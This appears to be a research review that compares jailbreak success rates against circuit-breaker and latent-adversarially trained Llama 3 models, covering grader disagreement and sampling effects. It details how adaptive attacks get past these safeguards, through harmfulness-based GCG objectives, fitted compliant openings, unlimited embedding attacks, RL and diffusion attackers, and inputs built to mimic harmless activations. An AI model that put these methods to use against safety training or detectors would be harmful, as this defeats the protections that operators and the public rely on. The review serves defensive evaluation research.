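*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) tests the released LAT model alongside its own defence. *MixAT* (2025) also tests the LAT model alongside its own method, which adds embedding perturbations to requests already rewritten to be persuasive. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares the released circuit-breaker (RR) models with a related method of its own. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) introduces a new attack and includes standard attacks on the RR model for reference.

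| Test | Requests | Grader | Attack settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 240 from HarmBench | GPT-4o, with human review | HarmBench defaults |
| Yu and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench, 200 from AdvBench | Average of three classifiers | HarmBench defaults |
| *MixAT* | 40 from HarmBench | HarmBench's classifier | GCG, 500 steps; AutoDAN, 100 steps; PAIR, 20 parallel attempts of 3 rounds |
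| Yousefpour and colleagues | 320 for GCG, 240 for prefilling | HarmBench's classifier | Prefilling with a non-refusing opening |

The request counts for Yousefpour and colleagues are inferred from their percentages. The percentages in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* are all even, which suggests 50 requests. That paper used Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, as the attacker model for PAIR.

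The next table gives the success rates in per cent against the hardened Llama 3, with the rate against the unhardened model in brackets where the same test includes it.

| Test | Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Prefilling | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | RR | 2.9 | 5.4 | 0.4 | – | – |
| *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* | RR | 2 (44) | 22 (66) | – | – | – |
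| Yousefpour and colleagues | RR | 3.4 | – | – | 3.3 | – |
| Li and colleagues | LAT | 2.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Yu and colleagues | LAT | 9.1 (27.1) | 20.7 (29.9) | 0.1 (2.1) | – | – |
| *MixAT* | LAT | 0.0 (47.5) | 20.0 (67.5) | 0.0 (22.5) | – | 0.0 (94.0) |

The ranking of the two models depends on which results are compared. PAIR's success rate against LAT in *MixAT* is almost four times its rate against RR in the Scale AI tests, but its rate against RR in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* is almost four times its rate against LAT in the Scale AI tests. Each model's results vary much more between tests than the two models differ in the one test that includes both.

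PAIR's results vary so much partly because they depend on which language model writes the prompts. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* reports that PAIR broke the unhardened Llama 3 on 20 per cent of requests with Vicuna as the attacker and on 66 per cent with Mixtral. Results also vary by chance between runs. *MixAT* ran its attacks three times on a Zephyr model hardened with Xhonneux and colleagues' embedding-space training, and PAIR succeeded on 42.5, 17.5 and 5.0 per cent of the 40 requests. A ten-point difference between two papers therefore means little.

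Results from different papers are easiest to compare fairly when the unhardened model did about equally badly in each. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* and *MixAT* come close to this. PAIR broke the unhardened Llama 3 on 66 per cent of requests in the first and 67.5 per cent in the second, and GCG on 44 and 47.5 per cent. PAIR succeeded on 22 per cent of requests against RR and 20 per cent against LAT, while GCG succeeded on 2 per cent against RR and none against LAT. These tests used few requests, but like the Scale AI tests, they show no clear difference between the two models under standard automated attacks. They also suggest that PAIR is several times as effective against both models as the Scale AI tests found.

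The transferred attack TAP-T broke the circuit-breaker model (RR) on 32 per cent of requests, down from 76 per cent. In *MixAT*, TAP broke the latent-adversarially trained model (LAT) on 10 per cent, down from 47.5 per cent. Because the two tests used different versions of the attack, they don't establish that LAT is the stronger defence, even though the attack's success rate fell to 21 per cent of its starting value against LAT and 42 per cent against RR.

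### LAT under other attacks

In Yu and colleagues' tests, GCG kept 33 per cent of its original success against LAT, compared with 5 per cent in the developers' tests. Grading error probably explains part of the gap, since the three classifiers also judged 3.25 per cent of LAT's answers to plain requests to be harmful, while its developers recorded none.

LAT's generalization gap varies less across tests than its attack success rates do. With GCG as the near attack and PAIR as the far one, the gap is 36 points in Yu and colleagues' tests, 30 points in *MixAT* and 32 points in the developers' own tests. The three teams, each using a different grader, all found that LAT protects much better against GCG than against PAIR.

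Refusal training helped much less in Yu and colleagues' experiments than in Sheshadri and colleagues'. GCG succeeded against Yu and colleagues' refusal-trained model 28.3 per cent of the time, compared with 27.1 per cent for the original Llama 3, and PAIR succeeded 29.1 per cent of the time, compared with 29.9 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues' refusal training cut GCG's success rate by four fifths. Yu and colleagues trained the model only to make refusals more probable, while Sheshadri and colleagues also trained it to make harmful answers less probable. This additional "away" loss may account for much of the benefit of refusal training in the LAT paper, though the training data also differed.

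*MixAT* includes some attacks missing from the Scale AI tests. PAP, which rewrites a request using a list of persuasion techniques, succeeded on 22.5 per cent of requests against LAT and 45.0 per cent against the unhardened model. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 25.0 and 82.5 per cent respectively. *MixAT*'s equivalent of the ensemble score, taken over plain requests and six attacks, was 40 per cent for LAT and 90 per cent for the unhardened model. LAT's score was four times the 10.0 per cent from the Scale AI ensemble because *MixAT* used a different set of attacks and a stronger PAIR.

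The results favour LAT more clearly on a few-shot attack, which is similar to many-shot prompting but shorter. The attack succeeded 94 per cent of the time against the unhardened Llama 3 and never against the released LAT model. LAT's developers had tested many-shot prompting only in combination with GCG.

LAT did badly against an attacker who changes its activations. Yu and colleagues computed the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests inside the model and removed it while the model answered. This attack succeeded on 45.0 per cent of requests against LAT, compared with 53.3 per cent against the original model. The activation-space attack in Zou and colleagues' tests kept only a tenth of its success against RR. The two attacks are similar but not identical, so these results are only weak evidence that RR is the stronger defence against someone who holds the weights. That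 would make sense, because LAT teaches the model to refuse and removing the refusal signal directly undoes that training, while RR does not depend on refusal.

### RR under other attacks

In Yousefpour and colleagues' tests of the released RR model, prefilling succeeded on 3.3 per cent of requests, the same rate that the model's developers, Zou and colleagues, reported. GCG succeeded on 3.4 per cent, close to the developers' 2.5. The embedding-space attack succeeded on about 24 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent in the developers' tests. The 24 per cent is inferred from the reported average of 10.17 per cent over the three attacks that need more than chat access.

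The same model gave harmful answers to 13.4 per cent of plain HarmBench requests (43 of 320), a higher rate than under GCG. Zou and colleagues had reported 1.2 per cent, but they left out the copyright requests, and HarmBench has 320 text requests for testing only if those are included. RR's training set concentrates on harmful instructions, so most of the difference may come from the model reproducing song lyrics on request.

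None of the outside tests in the table ran prefilling against LAT, so the evidence for RR's advantage on that attack is still the developers' figures, which come from two teams that used different graders.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) conflicts with every other test, all of which put GCG's success rate against RR models below 4 per cent. On 100 GCG prompts, with a classifier from the Llama Guard family as the grader, the unhardened Llama 3 answered safely 84 per cent of the time and the circuit-breaker version only 65 per cent, so GCG succeeded more than twice as often against the circuit-breaker model. The paper also describes circuit breakers as mapping harmful inputs to a predefined refusal direction. RR has no target direction, so the version tested may not be the standard method. This result deserves little weight until someone reproduces it.

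### Released models and retrained ones

Outsiders who want a baseline can download the developers' model or train their own with the published code. The two options can produce very different results, especially for LAT.

*MixAT* tests both the released LAT model and one retrained with the public code, and reports that the retraining did not reproduce the released model's robustness. GCG succeeded on none of the requests against the released model and on 17.5 per cent against the retrained one. PAIR's success rate rose from 20.0 to 37.5 per cent, and the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 40.0 to 67.5 per cent. The retrained model refused fewer harmless requests, so it may trade some robustness for usefulness. On Zephyr 7B, one LAT model stayed useful, but PAIR still broke it on 85.0 per cent of requests. Another, trained with a different loss for ordinary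 behaviour, resisted attacks better, but its MMLU score fell from 56.2 to 22.9. This fits the LAT developers' remark that their results were sensitive to the choice of settings.

Retraining matters less for RR on Llama 3. Across eight tests, attacks succeeded on average 8.6 per cent of the time against Yousefpour and colleagues' retrained circuit-breaker model and 8.0 per cent against the released one. On Mistral the averages were 19.2 and 11.7 per cent, and GCG succeeded 25.0 per cent of the time against the retrained model and 9.4 per cent against the released one. Yousefpour and colleagues used different training data from Zou and colleagues, which may explain the gap.

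*AnchorRep* (2026) retrained circuit breakers from scratch to rule out influences from outside the published recipe, because the released RR model had scored anomalously high on MT-Bench. If the released model did receive additional training, part of its robustness could come from that training. The same doubt applies to any test of a downloaded model, including the Scale AI comparison, which shows how two particular sets of weights behaved. The *MixAT* results show that another team following the LAT recipe can end up with a considerably weaker model.

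## What happens when the attack is adapted to the defence?

In Li and colleagues' tests, none of the six automated attacks succeeded on more than 6 per cent of requests to either RR or LAT. All six used settings chosen before either defence existed. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence it faces. Several teams have since built stronger attacks and tried them on the circuit-breaker models. GCG's success rate against the RR version of Llama 3 rose from 2 to 48 per cent. An improved embedding-space attack reached 100 per cent, and so did an attacker model trained against circuit breakers. LAT has been tested this way much less. In the one such test that covers both defences, attacks succeeded against each on about half of the requests or more.

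### Consistent objectives

An automated attack searches for inputs that improve a number, called its objective. A low success rate may mean that the model is robust, that the search was too short, or that the objective favoured the wrong inputs.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, trace many low scores to the objective. They borrow a requirement from earlier work on attacks against classifiers, which held that a strong adaptive attack needs a consistent objective, meaning that a better value must always go with a stronger attack. Write J(x) for the objective's value on an input x and H(x) for the probability that the model answers x harmfully. The objective is consistent if

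J(x₁) > J(x₂) implies H(x₁) > H(x₂)

GCG's objective is the probability of the affirmative target t, the fixed compliant opening. The probability of a harmful answer also depends on what the model writes next:

H(x) = p(t | x) · h_t(x) + (1 − p(t | x)) · h_o(x)

Here h_t is the probability that the answer is harmful if the model starts with the target opening, and h_o is the probability if it starts any other way. GCG searches only for prompts that raise p(t | x).

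Suppose one string gives the target opening a probability of 0.6, but only 5 per cent of the answers with that opening are harmful, and none of the others are. The chance of a harmful answer is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. A second string gives the target opening a probability of 0.1, but half of the answers with that opening are harmful, as are 20 per cent of the others. Its chance of a harmful answer is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23. GCG would keep the first string and discard the second, even though the second is nearly eight times as effective.

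Geisler and colleagues report a case in which GCG found a string that made Gemma 1.1 7B, an open model from Google, begin with the target opening more than 60 per cent of the time, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly.

The affirmative target is especially poorly suited to attacking RR. Circuit breakers take effect once harmful text appears, so they mainly lower h_t, which GCG's objective does not include. GCG could therefore fully optimise its objective and still get gibberish. The objective suits R2D2 better, because it at least measures the probability of the opening, which R2D2's training reduced.

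### The embedding-space attack, run again

The embedding-space attack was the first of the developers' tests that outsiders repeated with a stronger version. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, thought the circuit breakers' original scores looked too good. An attacker who can set the input vectors to any values should be able to break any model, and attacks of this kind had reached 100 per cent success in other fields. Zou and colleagues' attack had reached only 92.1 and 80.4 per cent even against the undefended models, which suggests that the attack was weak.

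Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the attack in the developers' own code and kept the same grader. They replaced the original optimiser, which was very sensitive to its step size, with one that uses only the sign of the gradient. They also changed the starting point, because the original search began from a row of meaningless placeholder tokens, and the attacked models would write the required opening and then keep repeating the placeholder. Geisler and colleagues later described this inconsistency, in which an attack achieves its objective without getting a useful answer. Finally, Schwinn and Geisler generated 20 answers to each request over the course of the attack and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

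| Embedding-space attack | RR (Mistral) | RR (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' version | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100 | 100 |

The first two changes required no extra computation, and Schwinn and Geisler did not tune their settings. They checked 20 answers from each model by hand and found one that the grader had wrongly labelled harmful, though the model also gave harmful answers to that request. Three of 20 answers that the grader had labelled harmless were harmful. The 100 per cent success rate is therefore unlikely to be a grading error.

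The same attack also reached 100 per cent against Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B and the base version of Mistral 7B. Because every model fails this test, it can't show whether RR is better than ordinary refusal training. Schwinn and Geisler present it as a sanity check on evaluations. If a model appears to resist an unlimited attack on its embeddings, the evaluation is probably faulty.

The attack needs the model's weights, so the result is little evidence of how easily a user could break a model behind a chat service. People who have the weights can also use other methods, such as fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing.

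### A harmfulness objective for GCG

Geisler and colleagues then gave GCG an objective based on the answers the model actually produces. They took the method from REINFORCE, a standard algorithm in reinforcement learning for raising an expected reward when one can only sample outcomes. At each step the model under attack writes several answers, and HarmBench's classifier gives each a harmfulness score r between 0 and 1. Every answer then gets a weight, which is its own score minus the average of the others:

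wᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(K − 1)) · Σ_{j ≠ i} rⱼ

The attack searches for a string that raises the weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢ · log p(yᵢ | x), where yᵢ is the i-th of the K answers. Suppose three answers score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Each answer's weight is its score minus the mean of the other two, which gives 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.30 and 0.1 − 0.55 = −0.45. The search favours strings that make the first answer more probable and the other two less probable.

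If all the answers score the same, all the weights are zero and the search has no direction to move in, so Geisler and colleagues add a small constant that pushes the search away from the answers when all of them are harmless. They also include the standard affirmative opening among the answers at every step. Once the model has produced something harmful, they add the most probable harmful answer found so far. The search can then move from the human-written opening towards whatever harmful answer this particular model tends to give.

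The rest of GCG stayed the same, including 500 steps per request and a 20-token string. On the 200 plain requests in HarmBench, the new objective raised the success rate against the ordinary Llama 3 8B from 35 to 73 per cent, and against Llama 2 7B from 32 to 56 per cent. Against the RR version of Llama 3, the rate rose from 2 to 23 per cent.

Geisler and colleagues also report a 50 per cent success rate against RR, and their abstract sets this figure beside the 2 per cent, but the two cover different requests. For the 50 per cent, they replaced the standard opening with a harmful answer that an earlier attack had drawn from the undefended Llama 3, so they could include only requests on which that attack had worked. Ordinary GCG had broken the undefended model on 35 per cent of the list, or about 70 of the 200 requests. Half of those is 35, or 17.5 per cent of the full list. The 50 per cent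 therefore describes an easier set of requests and isn't comparable with the 23 per cent.

### The choice of opening

An attacker can also keep GCG's original objective and change the opening words it tries to elicit from the model. Thompson and Sklar tried this in 2024, a few days after Gray Swan released the RR models. The standard opening had failed on the request they were testing, but the fourth opening they tried worked. They called this a moderate vulnerability, but thought RR generalized better than most defences they had seen.

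A critic objected that Thompson and Sklar had chosen the opening on a single request and then evaluated it on the same one. The critic added that someone has to write a plausible opening for each request, and that developers could easily train against such openings. The critic judged RR by how much extra work it causes an attacker, and said that even a fourfold increase in the number of runs per success would be a strong result. Thompson and Sklar replied that robustness concerns the worst case, so a single failure is informative. They had seen the same weakness in Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-3. They also doubted that training against every possible opening would be easy, because there are so many.

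One request can show that a weakness exists but not how common it is. Geisler and colleagues measured how common it is using AdvPrefix, which automatically searches for openings suited to a given model. They fitted the openings to the undefended Llama 3. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for each combination of the two choices of opening and the two objectives.

| Objective | Opening | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with RR | Surviving share |
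|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the opening | Standard | 35 | 2 | 6% |
| Probability of the opening | Fitted to Llama 3 | 70 | 14 | 20% |
| Harmfulness of sampled answers | Standard | 73 | 23 | 32% |
| Harmfulness of sampled answers | Fitted to Llama 3 | 81 | 48 | 59% |

The surviving share of 6 per cent in the first row matches the developers' own result for GCG. Better openings alone raised the share to 20 per cent, so Thompson and Sklar's single case was not a fluke, though the 14 per cent also means that the defence still held for most requests. With both changes, GCG kept more than half of its success. The 48 per cent is a better figure to cite than the 50 because it covers the full list of requests.

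For the results in the lower half of the table, HarmBench's classifier both guided the search and scored the output, so the search could exploit the classifier's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues looked at random examples and found no systematic problem, but they report that the RR model often begins to stutter late in its answers. Some of the successes may therefore be less useful to an attacker than a harmful answer from the original Llama 3.

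Their objective isn't strictly consistent either, as they acknowledge. The weight of each answer depends on the others in the set, which change from step to step, and the set contains only one random answer to save compute. With more samples, this kind of attack might do better than 48 per cent.

### Attackers that learn from the model's replies

All the attacks described so far need access to the model's weights. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked circuit breakers using only the model's replies. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack a model. For each defence, they chose the attack that seemed most likely to work.

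The attack on circuit breakers used reinforcement learning. An attacker language model with no safety training proposes a prompt, reads the reply and its score, and tries again, up to five times in a session. It runs 32 sessions per request, for up to 160 tries, and training updates its weights so that later sessions start from a better attacker. PAIR uses a similar loop but doesn't update its attacker's weights. The reinforcement-learning attack broke circuit breakers on 100 per cent of the HarmBench requests. The researchers checked the successes by hand to make sure that the attacks weren't exploiting the grader.

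Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences that train on existing attacks, and conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalize. This explanation fits RR less well than their result does, because RR never trains on attacks. The 100 per cent success rate instead counts against its developers' expectation that rerouting would work on any attack. The attacker may have found prompts that draw out harmful answers without producing the activations that RR learned to reroute, but the success rate alone can't show whether this happened.

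Other defences that depend on activations have failed in the same way. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Bailey and colleagues got past leading defences of this type with attacks designed to produce both a harmful answer and activations that look like those of a harmless conversation. The harmfulness probes that Zou and colleagues compared with RR may be open to the same kind of attack.

### One adapted attack on both defences

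Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, ran the same learned attack on RR and LAT. Their attacker is a diffusion language model, which fills in a masked stretch of text in any order instead of writing from left to right. It writes 32-token prompts, the target model answers them, and a StrongREJECT grader scores the answers. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the successful ones. The attacker has access only to the target's replies.

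They trained one attacker for each target on 60 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and held back another 40. Every attack could draw up to 512 answers per request, and a request counted as broken if any answer scored above 0.8. The table shows how many of the 100 requests each attack broke, calculated from the percentages they reported for the two groups. It also includes Jailbreak-R1, an earlier attacker model trained by reinforcement learning.

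| Attack | Llama 3 | RR | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 56 | 0 | 10 |
| PAIR | 36 | 8 | 8 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 70 | 15 | 28 |
| Diffusion attacker, before training | 55 | 29 | 19 |
| Diffusion attacker, after training | 76 | 66 | 51 |

Both models again look robust against GCG and PAIR, but the trained attacker broke RR on 66 requests and LAT on 51. It broke the undefended Llama 3 on 76, so it kept 87 per cent of its success against RR and 67 per cent against LAT. Training the attacker added 37 successes on RR and 32 on LAT, but only 21 on the undefended model. The same attack broke a model hardened with Xhonneux and colleagues' embedding-space training on 55 requests, close to the result for LAT.

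The 15-point gap between RR and LAT comes mostly from the 40 requests that the attacker had not trained on. It broke RR on 72 per cent of them and LAT on 45 per cent. On the 60 training requests, the rates were 62 and 55 per cent, a difference of four requests, which could be due to chance.

Grading adds more doubt. One of the researchers labelled a sample of the answers that the grader had passed, without knowing which attack or model had produced them. Limbach and colleagues then corrected their success rates for false positives, which lowered RR's rate considerably, but they didn't apply the correction to LAT. The human red teamers in Li and colleagues' study had also ranked the two models in the opposite order. Neither result is strong enough to show which defence holds up better against a determined attacker.

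Adding a separate detector to RR reduced the attack's success. The detector reads both the prompt and the answer and replaces harmful answers with a fixed refusal. The attack still succeeded on 35 per cent of the training requests and 57 per cent of the others.

### How closely researchers have tested LAT

LAT has received much less adaptive testing than RR. Schwinn and Geisler attacked two RR models and three models without circuit breakers. Geisler and colleagues attacked RR and five ordinary chat models. Nasr and colleagues did not include LAT among their 12 defences. Among these teams, only Limbach and colleagues tested LAT, and they used a general attack that adjusts itself to any target, not one designed around LAT's training.

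Part of the reason may be that RR's developers made a bolder claim. They reported strong results against an embedding-space attack with no limit on its size, which made Schwinn and Geisler suspicious. LAT's developers did not test LAT against that attack. If Schwinn and Geisler are right that an unlimited attack on the embeddings should break any model, it would break LAT too.

Nasr and colleagues give a reason to expect LAT to be more robust than RR. They report that, in earlier work on image models, only training that searched for new attacks at every step gave meaningful robustness, and it protected only against the kinds of attack used in the search. LAT trains this way, unlike RR. The lower attack success rate against LAT in Limbach and colleagues' test fits this argument, but the attack still succeeded on half of the requests. Until someone tests LAT against GCG with a harmfulness objective,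 its low GCG scores have the same weakness that RR's had in 2024.

### Whether an adapted GCG is still held out

Every new attack in this section is held out for RR by the usual definition, because none of them existed when its developers finished training. That definition depends only on what the defender knew, whereas an attack is adaptive because of what the attacker knew about the defence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, treats held-out and adaptive attacks as separate tests. Held-out attacks show whether a defence generalizes across a stated range of attacks, and adaptive attacks show how the defence changes what an attacker can exploit.

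The attacks used different amounts of information about RR. Thompson and Sklar chose their opening by trying several on the RR model. Schwinn and Geisler changed the starting point of their attack after seeing what the attacked models wrote. Geisler and colleagues tuned nothing for RR, but their objective depends on the attacked model's answers, so it adapts automatically. They fitted the AdvPrefix openings to the undefended model, so those openings contain no information about RR.

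The last case matters most for the developers' claim of generalization, because nobody adapted GCG with the fitted openings to the defence. It uses the same search and the same kind of objective as ordinary GCG, yet it kept 20 per cent of its success against RR, compared with 6 per cent for the standard version. Some of RR's apparent robustness to GCG was therefore specific to the opening that HarmBench uses.

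The results from adapted attacks count against the claim that RR blocks harmful text whatever the input, but not against the narrower claim that it resists unadapted attacks. Geisler and colleagues measured a 2 per cent success rate for standard GCG, almost exactly the developers' result, and Limbach and colleagues measured zero. An attacker who only runs published tools at their default settings would still find RR hard to break.

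### What the attacker has to spend

Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignore how much effort an attack takes. As is usual in computer security, they assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and ask only whether the defence works. They argue that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day gives no real security. The critic of Thompson and Sklar's test instead wanted to measure how much extra work a defence causes.

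A rough version of that measure is the undefended model's success rate divided by the hardened model's. If an attack takes the same effort per request on both models, the ratio is how many times as many requests the attacker must try per success on the hardened model. For Llama 3 with and without RR, the ratio is 35 / 2 = 17.5 under ordinary GCG, 5 under GCG with fitted openings, and about 3.2 under the harmfulness objective with the standard opening. With both improvements it is 1.7, so by this measure they cut RR's protection by a factor of ten. The ratio is less relevant to someone who wants the answer to one particular request, because successes on other requests don't help them.

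The improved attacks take longer to run. Geisler and colleagues measured ordinary GCG at 1.3 seconds per step on a single high-end GPU, or about 11 minutes per request over 500 steps. With the harmfulness objective, a step took 2.6 seconds when the answers were short and harmless and up to 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful, or between 22 minutes and nearly two hours per request. AdvPrefix adds around five minutes per request on two GPUs. Renting GPUs for this long is a small expense for an organisation and affordable for many individuals.

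*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) counts the number of answers an attacker samples as part of the attack's compute budget. An attacker who wants the most harm for the least compute doesn't need a prompt that works every time, and may do better by sampling more answers from a mediocre prompt than by continuing to improve it.

For attacks that only use the model's replies, the number of messages may matter more than computing time. GCG checks 512 candidate strings at each of its 500 steps, or 256,000 per request, but runs on the attacker's own hardware, where nobody else can see it. Limbach and colleagues' attack draws up to 512 answers per request from the target, and a company that runs the model as a service can notice that traffic. OpenAI suspended the team's account during their early experiments, even though they held a research grant for red teaming.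 The released RR and LAT models lack this protection because anyone can download them and attack them as many times as they like.

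## How much do the grader, the number of attempts and over-refusal change the figures?

Grading the same experiments with a different classifier can raise an attack's success rate from 9 to 54 per cent. Giving an attacker 20 tries instead of one can raise the rate from 2.5 to about 40 per cent. A model that refuses more harmless requests will usually refuse more attacks too, even if it is no better at telling the two apart. Each of these effects can be larger than the differences between RR and RT-EAT-LAT under automated attack.

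### Two graders on the same experiments

Sheshadri and colleagues published their results twice, once with a StrongREJECT grader and once with HarmBench's classifier. Each cell of the table gives the StrongREJECT rate first, then the HarmBench rate, both in per cent.

| Model | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 17.7 / 39.0 | 27.7 / 59.4 | 8.2 / 22.9 | 16.8 / 41.7 | 20.8 / 94.9 |
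| Llama 2, refusal training only | 12.2 / 31.7 | 10.6 / 22.6 | 11.1 / 28.5 | 21.0 / 49.0 | 10.2 / 45.8 |
| Llama 2, R2D2 | 6.5 / 18.0 | 7.3 / 21.5 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 2.8 | 2.6 / 11.1 |
| Llama 2, RT-EAT | 3.0 / 17.7 | 4.3 / 14.6 | 0.7 / 2.1 | 1.9 / 8.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Llama 2, RT-EAT-LAT | 2.5 / 5.0 | 2.9 / 12.2 | 0.6 / 2.1 | 0.7 / 1.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3, original | 8.9 / 54.0 | 48.8 / 72.9 | 15.1 / 27.1 | 19.7 / 59.6 | 16.5 / 32.3 |
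| Llama 3, refusal training only | 14.3 / 60.3 | 13.5 / 22.9 | 1.0 / 2.1 | 3.9 / 8.3 | 3.3 / 14.9 |
| Llama 3, RT-EAT-LAT | 3.3 / 9.3 | 6.8 / 10.1 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.9 / 2.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

HarmBench's classifier always gives a success rate at least as high as StrongREJECT's. The gap is widest for many-shot prompting against the original Llama 2, where StrongREJECT gives 20.8 per cent and HarmBench's classifier gives 94.9 per cent. Much of the difference probably comes from poor answers, which only StrongREJECT marks down. An answer rated 2 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness scores 0.25 under StrongREJECT, but HarmBench's classifier could count it as a full success.

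Even the StrongREJECT rates may be too high, as Sheshadri and colleagues warn, because of the false positives that their hand checks turned up.

False positives matter most for hardened models. If a fraction r of answers is really harmful, and a grader recognises a share t of the harmful answers but wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the recorded rate is

recorded = t · r + f · (1 − r)

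A grader that is reliable on an undefended model can be nearly useless on a hardened one. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of real successes (t) and 3 per cent of failed attempts (f). On an undefended model with a true success rate (r) of 50 per cent, the recorded rate is 45 + 1.5 = 46.5 per cent, and only about one recorded success in 30 is false. On a hardened model with r = 1 per cent, the recorded rate is 0.9 + 2.97 = 3.87 per cent, and about three in four recorded successes are false.

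### Conclusions that depend on the grader

For each base model and attack in the table, changing the grader never reverses the order of two models, although it creates or breaks some ties. Refusal training raises PAIR's success rate on Llama 3 under both graders.

The ranking of the attacks depends on the grader. On the original Llama 3, PAIR was the weakest of the five attacks under StrongREJECT but the third strongest under HarmBench's classifier. The grader also changes the estimate of how well LAT generalizes. Switching from StrongREJECT to HarmBench's classifier lowers PAIR's surviving share on Llama 3 from 37 to 17 per cent and narrows the gap between PAIR and GCG from 32 points to 14. *MixAT* also used HarmBench's classifier but found a gap of 30 points, so the grader can't be the only thing that affects the gap.

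The latent stage of training looks more useful under HarmBench's classifier than under StrongREJECT. On Llama 2, it lowered PAIR's success rate by only 0.5 points under StrongREJECT, but under HarmBench's classifier the rate fell from 17.7 ± 0.8 to 5.0 ± 0.2 per cent, a drop of 12.7 points with a standard error of about 0.8. GCG's rate fell from 8.0 to 1.8 per cent under the same classifier, also well beyond what noise would explain. One possible reason the graders differ on PAIR is that it mostly draws weak answers from RT-EAT, which only HarmBench's classifier counts as successes.

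The regraded figures also allow a closer comparison between LAT and RR, because Zou and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier too.

| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Original, RR tests | RR | Surviving share | Original, LAT tests | RT-EAT-LAT | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 12.4 | 1.2 | 10% | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0% |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 40% | 54.0 | 9.3 | 17% |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 6% | 59.6 | 2.1 | 4% |
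| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 4% | 72.9 | 10.1 | 14% |

With different graders, PAIR and GCG seemed more than twice as effective against the original Llama 3 in the RR tests as in the LAT tests. With the same classifier, both attacks are more effective in the LAT tests, PAIR nearly three times as much. The different graders had masked a difference in the requests or in how the two teams ran PAIR. The smaller share of PAIR's success that survives LAT is therefore weak evidence that LAT works better than RR. RR still looks better against prefilling, but LAT's figure has a standard error of 6.9 points across three training runs, so using the same classifier does not settle that comparison either.

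### Wider disagreement between graders

StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier are both fairly careful graders. Nguyen and colleagues compared cruder grading methods with a StrongREJECT-style grader running on Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, using 50 requests to each of three undefended models. The success rate for requests translated into languages with little training data was 96.0 per cent when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, 62.7 per cent with a classifier trained on human preferences, and 2.7 per cent with the StrongREJECT-style grader. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

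No constant factor converts one grader's results into another's. The preference-trained classifier gave DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in nested fiction, a success rate of zero, while the StrongREJECT-style grader gave it 37.3 per cent. For translated requests, the preference-trained classifier was far more lenient. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which grader is wrong. Determining that requires independent labels for individual answers.

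Multi-turn conversations are harder to grade, because a model can refuse the final request after giving away useful information earlier. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared the self-reported success rates of multi-turn attacks with the rates when three judges all had to agree. The rates dropped most for attacks that had used lenient yes-or-no judges. Li and colleagues' human tests were also mostly multi-turn. Their final GPT-4o check treated RR and LAT almost alike, so it can't explain the 24-point gap between them.

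A language model acting as judge can also give different verdicts on the same jailbreak. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, used two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to judge jailbreaks against five models. They compared the usual single verdict with a stricter rule that counts a jailbreak as successful only if the judge rules it harmful ten times in a row. The stricter rule lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points in all 11 configurations. For PAIR, the rate fell from 96 to 80 per cent. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its verdicts, to zero.

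Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts overstate success, but part of the drop comes from requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row. If a judge correctly recognises a harmful answer 95 per cent of the time, ten independent verdicts will all be correct only 0.95¹⁰ = 60 per cent of the time, so the rule would reject 40 per cent of genuine jailbreaks. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, with PAIR first, then TAP, then simple resampling.

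### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Most of the published rates for RR and LAT allow one final answer per request. A real attacker can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

RR's developers reported that GCG succeeded on 2.5 per cent of requests to Llama 3 and PAIR on 7.5 per cent. If every try had an independent 2.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent.

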